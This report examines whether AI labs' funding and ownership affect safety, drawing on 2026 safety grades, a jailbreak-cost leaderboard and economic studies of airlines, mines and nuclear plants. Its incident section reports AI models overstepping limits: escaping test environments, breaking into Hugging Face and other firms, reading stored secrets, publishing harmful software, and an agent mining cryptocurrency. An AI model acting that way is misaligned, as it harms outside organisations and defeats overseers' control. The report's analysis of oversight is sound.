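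Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks nevertheless rose from C+ to B-, so the grade alone does not show the retreat. Reviewers had more to credit, including the new risk reports, a yearly outside check on whether Anthropic follows its procedures, and a second framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with new laws. Meta's grade also rose, from D+ to C-, OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C.

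In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development. Google DeepMind's chief executive had already said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three made their support conditional on other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

### Clauses tied to competitors

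Some company policies already used the same reasoning before 2026. In the GovAI study *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) read thirteen safety frameworks and found that at least six companies weigh the risk of their own models against that of competitors' models. Two are independent labs (Anthropic and OpenAI) and four are Big Tech companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon).

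OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, is one of the most explicit. If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Microsoft and Amazon are much vaguer. They consider how much a model adds to what existing tools allow, and those tools may include rival models.

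Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can apply such a clause reliably. The company would have to know how capable a rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and whether weakening its own safeguards would add to the total risk. Companies struggle to assess capabilities and safeguards even for their own models.

The third depends on the kind of harm. A terrorist who can already get help from one unprotected model may gain little from a second. But if each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or almost 2%. Harm to users' mental health also grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. And if every company accepts a small increase in risk because its rivals have, the increases add up, and all of them end up following the standard of the least careful developer.

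By a simple count, these clauses are more common in Big Tech. All four Big Tech companies with a framework have one, compared with two of the five independent labs (xAI, Magic and Cohere don't). If funding had no effect on which six of these nine companies had a clause, there would be a 12% chance that all four Big Tech companies had one. But the count ignores how much the wording varies, and the two independent labs with a clause state their permission to lower safeguards more plainly than Microsoft or Amazon do.

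The dates are more informative because they suggest a shared cause. Anthropic had allowed for an extreme emergency since 2023 and broadened its clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April, half a year before its restructuring. Six companies with very different sources of money thus adopted similar reasoning within about seven months. Competition is the obvious cause, and imitation may have contributed, since many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

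Neither version of the funding-model hypothesis alone can explain the whole retreat from pause pledges. Dependence on outside investors cannot explain why Google and Meta retreated, since they can pay for their AI work with advertising revenue, and a parent company's orders cannot explain why Anthropic and OpenAI did, since they have no parent. Funding could still affect how strongly each company feels the competition, because a lab that falls behind may lose its investors, while a division that falls behind may lose users for its parent. A comparison of group averages would not reveal this pressure if it affected both groups equally.

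## How much of a grade reflects safety practice?

Only part of a grade reflects safety practice. A rating can measure what a company publishes, what it does, or what harm results. FLI and SaferAI cannot inspect a company the way a hygiene inspector can inspect a restaurant's kitchen, so they have to work mostly from what companies write about themselves.

Only five of FLI's 37 indicators come close to measuring results. Four are sets of standard tests on the models, and the fifth is the record of major incidents. All five are in the current harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighted that domain's nine indicators equally, these five would make up about 9% of the overall score. The incident record, the only one of the five that covers harm outside a test, would make up about 2%.

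### Documents and conduct

The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It also finds it hard to tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. For example, it considers spending on protecting model weights from theft a critical practice, but its index leaves this spending out because companies rarely disclose it.

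Even the indicators that measure what companies do depend on documents. FLI designed its risk assessment domain to cover tests that companies have run, rather than promises to run them. But most of the evidence comes from the companies' own reports, and almost no company has an independent expert check its results. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also offer to pay some of the outsiders who test their models.

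A company that discloses its practices can look worse than one that doesn't. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. FLI's report criticised that. Other companies may do the same or worse, but they hadn't disclosed the information reviewers would have needed to judge this.

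When an AI lab is a division of a larger company, the people who make reassuring statements may not control the company's conduct. FLI's reviewers contrasted the public messages of Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, with Google's political activity, which they found "largely uncooperative on policy". They saw a similar gap at xAI between Elon Musk's statements and the company's. FLI concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to safety practice.

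SaferAI's ratings reflect conduct less directly because they cover only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues say this can make a company score too low if its internal practices are strong but its document is thin, or too high if it ignores its own detailed document. Outsiders can't tell which error has occurred without an independent audit. Because SaferAI scores only whether a commitment exists, a company could also earn marks for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor with too little expertise or independence to find problems.

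xAI broke a commitment of this kind in July 2025. In its framework it had promised to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Grok 4 also did well enough on cyberattack tests to exceed thresholds in xAI's draft framework that the company dropped from the final version a month later. (xAI did publish a model card for Grok 4.1 that November.) SaferAI's method could penalise the missing thresholds, but not the missing model card.

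### The case for grading promises

The main defence of grading documents is that other people can use them to hold companies to account. Stelling and colleagues argue that when a company states how much risk it will accept, everyone can see if it later weakens that commitment. Reviewers could object to the retreat from pause pledges, for example, only because the companies had put the pledges in writing. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but they see that exposure as the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

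A dispute in February 2026 followed this pattern. California's SB 53 allows fines when a company violates its own framework, and it also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to keep a model with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that the model had reached that risk level and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

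OpenAI's answer supports SaferAI's practice of marking down vague language, since outsiders can only enforce a promise whose meaning is clear. But it doesn't make the scores better evidence about funding, because careless companies can also write promises, even though a written promise makes careless behaviour riskier later.

### Grading the legal structure

One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators brings the funding model directly into the grade, because it covers whether a company's legal structure and ownership allow it to put safety ahead of short-term profit. The institute gave reviewers long entries on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and on the foundation that controls OpenAI. It described Google DeepMind as a "For-profit company (part of Google)", and Meta and Alibaba Cloud only as for-profit companies.

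FLI includes the indicator because it believes legally binding commitments can override financial pressure. That may be true, but it is close to the funding-model hypothesis itself, so using the scores to test whether structure makes a company safer partly compares structure with itself. However, the indicator rewards unusual charters more than independence. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral are independent labs, and their entries are as short as Meta's.

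With equal weights, this indicator is worth a quarter of its domain, or 1/24 of the overall score. Even if Anthropic earned an A on it and Google DeepMind an F, it would account for only 4.0 ÷ 24 = 0.17 points, about a quarter of the 0.65-point gap between their overall scores. If a reviewer treated structure as half of the domain, the effect would double to 0.33 points.

FLI scored the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy out of 10 and gave Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. The scores for Anthropic and Google are too close to explain why Anthropic got a B for governance and Google DeepMind a C-. Company structure is one possible reason, and reviewers may well have given it extra weight. But Anthropic also publishes its whistleblowing policy, which Google DeepMind doesn't, and reviewers cited retaliation complaints and staff dissent over military contracts at Google DeepMind.

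A stricter check is to drop the whole governance domain, using the point value of each letter grade:

- Anthropic: (6 × 2.66 − 3.0) ÷ 5 = 2.59
- Google DeepMind: (6 × 2.01 − 1.7) ÷ 5 = 2.07

The gap between them narrows from 0.65 to about 0.52. The top four stay in the same order, with OpenAI at 2.34 and Meta at 1.32. The divisions' lead of 0.19 over the independents, with xAI counted as independent, would be between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on the exact scores behind the letter grades. The indicator is circular, but the result of the group comparison didn't depend on it.

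### Current harms

In current harms, the FLI domain closest to outcomes, the divisions average slightly higher than the independents. With letter grades converted to points, the divisions average (2.0 + 0.7 + 1.7) ÷ 3 = 1.47 and the independents average (2.7 + 2.0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 = 1.18. The result again depends on xAI, because the independents lead by 1.42 to 1.10 if it counts as part of SpaceX. The letter grades are also too coarse to measure gaps this small reliably, since an F covers a wide range of scores.

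OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the most alike of the nine companies apart from their funding. Both got a C, but on quite different evidence. OpenAI's model did better on most of the standard tests. Unlike OpenAI, Google puts a hidden watermark in text its models write. OpenAI has a longer list of incidents, including a 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the police, but the company only banned the account.

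Reviewers counted lawsuits over Character.AI as part of Google's record. Character.AI is a separate company whose founders had worked at Google and later returned, and Google says Character.AI designed and managed its own models. A parent company that invests in other AI developers will be graded on another company's conduct more often than a lab that only sells its own models.

The standard tests alone would produce a different ranking from the grades. The table gives the results for five of the companies.

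| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Alibaba Cloud | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | 34.8 | 42.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 | 47.1 |
| **Current harms grade** | B- | C | C | C- | F |

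xAI's model ties with Google's on three of the tests and beats it on the fourth, so xAI's F must come from other evidence, chiefly the sexual images that people made with Grok. One of Google's figures is doubtful. Its overall AIR-Bench score of 0.77 is lower than all four of the category scores beneath it, which run from 0.81 to 0.85, so the true figure is probably higher.

Among the eight companies with results (Meta has none), the divisions average higher than the independents on HELM Safety (0.93 to 0.85) and slightly higher on AIR-Bench and TrustLLM. The independents do better on the Center for AI Safety's tests. Mistral's low scores account for much of the divisions' lead, and without them the divisions are still clearly ahead only on HELM Safety. Reviewers didn't think highly of such tests, and one described passing them as "basic functionality".

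### The cost of breaking a model's safeguards

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran a harder test in July 2026. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A method counted as reliable only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

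| Rank | Model | Developer | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1= | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Over $14,000 (no method found) |
| 1= | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Over $14,000 (no method found) |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Under $300 |
| 4 | Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 ($24 for cyberattacks alone) |

FAR.AI's results are consistent with FLI's ranking, but the gaps between companies are very different. In FLI's overall scores, Google DeepMind is 0.27 points behind OpenAI and 1.36 ahead of xAI. By FAR.AI's estimates, OpenAI's model would cost at least 47 times as much to break as Google's, while Google's would cost at most about five times as much as xAI's. Google and xAI were also close on the standard tests. Google DeepMind looks closer to xAI when judged by its model's behavior than when judged by its overall grade.

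The leaderboard mildly supports the view that independent labs are more careful. SpaceX had owned xAI for five months by then, so the two independent labs ranked above the two divisions of larger companies. With four models, that order would occur by chance one time in six. A shortage of money can't easily explain Google's result, since Alphabet is rich and FAR.AI found that every weakness already had a known defence. Founding culture doesn't explain it either, because Google DeepMind was founded with safety in mind.

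Timing may partly explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the model FLI had graded in the spring, while the other three developers had since released newer ones. The US government had also temporarily restricted Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because of their capabilities, which gave Anthropic and OpenAI a strong reason to defend them well. FAR.AI tried only a sample of possible attacks with its own tools, so its results show how the models compare under those attacks, not that the top two are secure.

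### The break-ins of 2026

Events since the Summer 2026 edition offer another check on the grades. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Within about two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests.

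| Company | FLI grade | What its models entered | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Outside systems, in four incidents from January 2026 on | Its own reviews, July and September |
| OpenAI | C | Hugging Face, July | Its own announcement, July |
| Google DeepMind | C | Three companies, May | Press report, September |
| Meta | D+ | One company | Press report, August |

These four companies also have the highest FLI scores, so anyone who only counted break-ins might mistake a good grade for a sign of poor safety practice.

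Three of the four cases involved the same contractor, the security firm Irregular. It built or ran tests for Anthropic, Google and Meta that mistakenly left models connected to the internet. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) describes a similar fault in Google's. In the fourth case, OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

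An independent lab and two divisions thus had much the same accident. The security expert Katie Moussouris criticized both groups, telling Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, that she was surprised OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not been monitoring their models in real time.

Several of the incidents happened before FLI stopped collecting evidence on June 3, but reviewers could not have known about them. Anthropic did not find its own incidents until July. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been told they had no internet access.

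In September, Anthropic decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated reasons. The models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, and they had been reckless. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic also admitted that its checks before release had not indicated a problem this severe. A rater who accepted the July report would have recorded an explanation that the company later abandoned.

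### Why incident counts mislead

Companies differ in how many chances they have to cause an incident. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. A developer with the same risk per run but a tenth as many runs would expect 0.3 incidents. If incidents occurred independently, it would have a 74% chance (e^−0.3) of having none, without being any more careful. A developer that did no such testing would have no such incidents, but it would also know much less about its models.

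An incident also has to be noticed to be counted. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement, and its first search missed the incident from January. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Outside testers can also add to the count. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

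Companies also differ in how readily they disclose incidents. The two independent labs announced theirs, while the two divisions of larger companies confirmed theirs after journalists reported them. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026), Google stayed silent for months. This fits the idea that large parent companies are more guarded, but there are only four cases, and OpenAI could hardly have hidden a break-in at a platform as well known as Hugging Face.

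Alibaba is a counterexample. Its researchers reported in a paper that one of their agents had probed internal networks during training and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall detected the activity. FLI's reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud credit for handling the incident properly. If raters penalised every disclosed incident, they would encourage companies to stop looking for problems.

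### Outside review and the OpenAI dismissals

An outside reviewer who sees unpublished material can assess a company's conduct more directly. In September, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The investigation runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

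FLI's reviewers had counted Anthropic's commitment to outside review of such reports in its favour. Anthropic still deserves that credit after METR's criticism, because it let outsiders examine its evidence. But the credit was only for allowing the review, and reviewers grading from public documents could not have anticipated what METR would find.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said they had violated policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to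 investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three said Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

Neither side has published enough for an outsider to tell whether OpenAI enforced the kind of security rule that any careful developer needs or punished people for helping an outside investigation. If the researchers are right that it punished them, OpenAI's whistleblowing policy did not protect them, even though FLI had scored it nearly as highly as Anthropic's.

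The researchers also feared that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If so, fewer complaints may reach the public, and OpenAI's record could look better to a rater while its safety culture gets worse.

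## What kind of data could test whether funding affects safety?

To test whether funding affects safety, researchers need data on many organisations, with harm counted under common rules and changes in money or ownership that safety problems did not cause. Economists have had data close to this in aviation, manufacturing, nuclear power and mining. Most of their studies find that companies short of money have worse safety records. The type of owner also seems to matter, but its effect differs between studies. Comparing independent labs with Big Tech divisions mixes the effects of money and ownership, because a division has both a richer backer and a different type of owner.

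### Shortage of money

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether a poor year for profits led to more accidents in the next. An accident meant a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. Busy airlines have more accidents simply because they fly more, so Rose modelled the expected number as

expected accidents = departures × accident rate

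The accident rate could vary with the airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) in the previous year, the airline's experience, the length and location of its flights, and the year. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with an accident rate about 7% lower. At 1980s accident rates, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

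The link between low profits and accidents was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own average. Consistently good management could make some airlines both more profitable and safer than others, even if money had no effect on safety, but it can't explain why the same airline has more accidents after less profitable years. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines. Among the largest, profits made no clear difference to accidents, possibly because regulators watched those airlines more closely.

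In a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a researcher named Madsen found a more complicated pattern. Airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. An airline close to its profit target may be the most tempted to cut corners. A simple comparison of rich and poor companies would miss this pattern.

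In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) used a much larger sample of 2,251 US firms from 2002 to 2009 and measured injuries per hour worked at individual workplaces. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries were 5.6% higher the following year. Firms with more cash also had fewer injuries, but that link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Most comparisons of AI companies' scores by funding model use the simpler method of comparing different companies at one moment.

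To get closer to cause and effect, Cohn and Wardlaw looked for sudden changes in cash that had nothing to do with safety:

- In 2004, a US tax holiday made it cheap for companies to bring foreign profits home.
- In 2007 and 2008, credit markets froze, which hurt firms whose debts happened to fall due then.
- Throughout the period, swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies had, including for plants they owned in other industries.

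All three results link tighter finances to more injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that one standard deviation more cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The credit-freeze result is the weakest, because injury trends at the two sets of workplaces already differed before the freeze.

The oil result is the most relevant to Big Tech. A chemical plant owned by an oil company resembles Google DeepMind in that its parent's other business helps pay for it. Injuries at such plants fell when oil was expensive, which supports the idea that a rich parent can make a division more careful. But the evidence comes from only 150 workplaces at 19 firms, and some of the alternative calculations in the appendix show no clear effect.

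Why a company has more money also matters. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries in US metal mines rose when metal prices did. Stopping work to fix a hazard costs more when each tonne is worth more. Price changes that only added to a mine's cash, without making extra output more valuable, reduced injuries. The AI boom has probably had both effects, since it brings in money for testing and makes each week of delay more expensive.

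### Type of owner

Around 2001, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners sold power at market prices, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares how safety changed at the sold reactors with how it changed at the unsold ones. Its measures include fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. Safety did not get worse after the sales and may have improved, even though the reactors produced more electricity.

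Hausman (2014) suggests a reason in a summary for a London School of Economics blog. A reactor is very profitable while it runs, so an owner whose revenue depends on market prices loses a lot of money if a safety problem shuts it down. This incentive depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and it might not work at a plant that is about to close anyway. Hausman notes that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she had to assume that smaller events are a guide to it.

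AI developers have a weaker version of this incentive, because no regulator routinely shuts down models over their developer's poor safety record. The US government did restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but its stated reason was national security, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The nuclear result has not held up entirely. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of such studies and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Even on Lei and Tsai's figures, the sales did not make the reactors noticeably less safe.

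Private equity buyouts help separate the effect of who owns a company from the effect of its finances, because the new owners usually add a lot of debt to the company. Based on Cohn and Wardlaw's evidence, that debt alone should raise injuries. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compared workplaces of listed US companies bought out between 1997 and 2007 with others of similar size in the same industries. Injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% between the four years before a buyout and the four years after. The fall was smaller where the company took on more debt, although that estimate is less precise.

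So the change of owner apparently improved safety more than the debt harmed it. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners monitored operations more closely. Government inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, so the companies probably hadn't just stopped reporting injuries. The improvement appeared only in the second year. If AI labs change as slowly, FLI's Summer 2026 grades came much too early to measure SpaceX's effect on xAI.

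Funders can also gain control without buying a company. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety worsened after companies broke the terms of their loans, which lets lenders press for cost cuts. A lab with demanding investors could face similar pressure even if it is formally independent.

Findings on stock-market listing conflict more sharply. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) tracked 4,257 US coal mines and found that safety got worse when a mine came under a listed owner. Violations involving unlikely accidents rose by nearly 57%, and deaths also increased. Miners produced 13.2% more coal per hour. All of the effect came in years of falling coal prices, when managers may have been most anxious to impress shareholders who could not tell whether poor results were due to bad luck or bad management.

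*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite across a range of workplaces. Listed firms had fewer injuries than comparable private firms, which Liang and colleagues attribute to closer attention from the press and regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at the listed firms. The raw difference is small, with averages of 7.9 injuries per 100 employees at listed firms and 8.4 at private ones, according to the paper's online appendix.

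Both findings could be right. Managers under public scrutiny may prevent the ordinary injuries that everyone can count but still accept more risk of a rare disaster. If AI companies behave the same way, a count of everyday chatbot failures could make one type of owner look safer even though it ran a higher risk of catastrophe.

### AI ratings beside these studies

| Study | Organisations | Measure of safety | What changed |
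|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 35 airlines over 30 years | Accidents, allowing for number of flights | Profit in the previous year |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | 2,251 firms over 8 years | Injuries per hour worked | Debt and sudden changes in cash |
| Hausman | US nuclear reactors, about half of them sold | Malfunctions, fires, enforcement actions, radiation exposure | Sale to an independent producer |
| Cohn and colleagues | Workplaces of up to 244 listed companies | Injuries per employee | Private equity buyout |
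| Gilje and Wittry | 4,257 mines with 1,411 owners | Violations and deaths | Move between private and listed owners |
| FLI Index | 9 companies, 4 editions | Grades from a panel | One purchase of a lab (xAI) |

Rose's airlines had roughly a thousand accidents in total, which was barely enough to show a connection between their finances and their accidents. When she split her data into shorter periods, the uncertainty doubled and the results became inconclusive. Earlier researchers with only a few years of data had found little connection, and Rose thinks their samples were too small to reveal one. The FLI comparison has an even smaller sample.

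### How many companies would be enough?

The standard formula for comparing two groups of equal size gives the number of companies needed in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely companies' scores vary, and δ is the smallest gap worth detecting. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The nine Summer 2026 scores have a standard deviation of about 0.85. To detect a gap of half a point, researchers would need

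2 × 2.8² × 0.85² ÷ 0.5² = 45.3

or 46 companies on each side, 92 in total. With the three divisions and six independent labs that FLI grades now, the chance of detecting a half-point gap is only about 12%. For an 80% chance, the true gap would have to be at least 1.7 points, more than the distance between OpenAI and xAI.

The formula assumes that scores are roughly bell-shaped, that they vary equally in both groups and that each company's score is independent of the others'. The last assumption is doubtful because AI developers copy each other's policies and hire each other's staff. The formula also accounts only for chance. If safety-minded founders prefer independence, a sample of 92 companies would give a precise estimate of the gap in scores but wouldn't show whether funding caused it.

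Grading the same companies more often would hardly help. For the eight companies in both of FLI's last two editions, scores correlate at 0.96, so each new edition mostly repeats the previous one. At that correlation, averaging four editions would reduce the number of companies needed in each group only from 46 to 44.

Removing other sources of variation would help much more. Among companies with the same kind of founding culture, the standard deviation is about 0.35, which would reduce the number needed to eight companies in each group. That estimate is optimistic, because companies were labeled safety-founded after their scores were known.

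Following companies through a change of owner is even more efficient. Between the last two editions, the score changes of the five companies whose funding stayed the same had a standard deviation of 0.28. If that spread is typical, six or seven labs that changed owners and as many that did not would be enough to detect a half-point effect, allowing for the small sample. So far, xAI is the only lab that FLI has graded both before and after a sale.

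### What AI companies could report

Better measures would also help, since a panel's grade may change for reasons unrelated to a company's conduct. The most obvious candidate is testing time, which a company could report as the number of days testers had with a near-final model before its release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers days with some recent models, compared with months in the past. This measure bears directly on the claim that commercial pressure shortens testing. It would need adjusting as automated tests get faster, because five days in 2027 may allow more testing than a month did in 2023.

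The share of staff and computing power devoted to safety would measure effort more broadly. In 2023, OpenAI promised to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling highly capable AI. Fortune reported the following year that the team doing this research had never received anything close to that. An auditor could have checked such a promise, but only with an agreed definition of safety work. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, for example, is safety work that also improves the product, and a company that wanted to look careful could count all of it as safety.

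Delayed launches are harder to interpret. OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025, saying that it needed more safety tests. A delay like that may mean that the company was being careful, or that it started testing too late. Companies can also cite safety when a delay has some other cause. Delays would be easier to interpret if companies told an outside body, before testing began, their planned release date and which results would make them postpone.

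Incident counts would most closely match the data from the other industries, but researchers would also need a measure of exposure equivalent to Rose's departures, such as hours of use or the number of test runs. They would also need many incidents. Suppose two groups of companies have the same amount of use, and incidents happen independently. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's rate is 20% lower, researchers would need about 350 incidents in the worse group and 280 in the better one. To detect a rate 50% lower, they would need about 47 and 24. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had acknowledged a total of about nine break-ins by September 2026.

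Near misses would provide more data than accidents. In the 1980s, the airlines Rose studied reported 87 incidents per million departures, compared with three accidents. But near misses are easier to hide than accidents and often go unreported, and careful airlines may report more of theirs. Rose found almost no reported incidents on international flights, at most 5% of the number she would have expected based on domestic flights. She thought patchy reporting was at least part of the reason.

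Outside scrutiny can distort the count too. Bizet (2017) studied safety events at French nuclear stations and found that local monitoring made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but did not make them take more care. The most closely monitored stations would therefore report more events and look worse than the rest. An AI company under heavy scrutiny, such as one preparing to list its shares, could look worse for the same reason.

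FLI could ask for some of these figures itself. Its latest survey already has six questions on outside testing before release and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. But answering is voluntary, and the answers are unaudited.

### What the law requires

Governments can compel companies to report. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

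| Rules | What companies must report | To whom | Is it published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | The public | Yes, with redactions allowed |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services | Only anonymised yearly totals for incidents, from 2027 |
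| RAISE Act | Safety framework; safety incidents within 72 hours | The public for frameworks; New York State for incidents | Frameworks, plus yearly reports from a new state office |
| EU code | Safety framework; a report on each model; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to deal with severe risks |

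The public reports that SB 53 requires for new models will help most at first, because they name the company. Each report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved, so a researcher could compare independent labs with divisions release by release. None of the three sets of rules requires companies to publish their testing time, safety spending or delayed launches.

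The incident reports will be much less useful, because readers can't sort anonymised totals by type of owner. SB 53 also defines critical incidents narrowly. Three of its four kinds involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and the fourth covers models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The break-ins of 2026 hurt nobody, so most of them would probably not count. The EU code's definition is wider and includes serious cybersecurity breaches, but Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

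Other industries offer two ways around the secrecy. The US mine safety agency publishes each mine's accidents, violations, hours worked and owner, so Gilje and Wittry could follow mines from one owner to another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps its injury records for individual workplaces confidential but let Cohn and Wardlaw analyse them if they published nothing that identified a workplace. California or the EU could offer researchers similar access without exposing companies' secrets.

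Even complete records would come from only a dozen or so frontier developers. Counting each model separately would not solve this. If nine companies released 20 models each, the 180 releases would still come from only nine companies whose funding could be compared, just as the 150 workplaces in the oil study belonged to only 19 firms. Regulators could extend the reporting rules to smaller developers, but those developers' models pose different risks, and the companies may have no safety team to measure.

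It will be easier to test how a shortage of money affects safety than how the type of owner does, because a lab's finances change from quarter to quarter while its owner usually stays the same. A lab that lists its shares has to publish regular accounts. If researchers also knew how long each model was tested, they could compare the models a lab released when it was short of cash with those it released just after raising money. A general fall in investors' willingness to fund AI would provide an even better test, much as the credit freeze did for Cohn and Wardlaw, because it would mainly affect labs that happened to need money that quarter rather than those that had just raised it.
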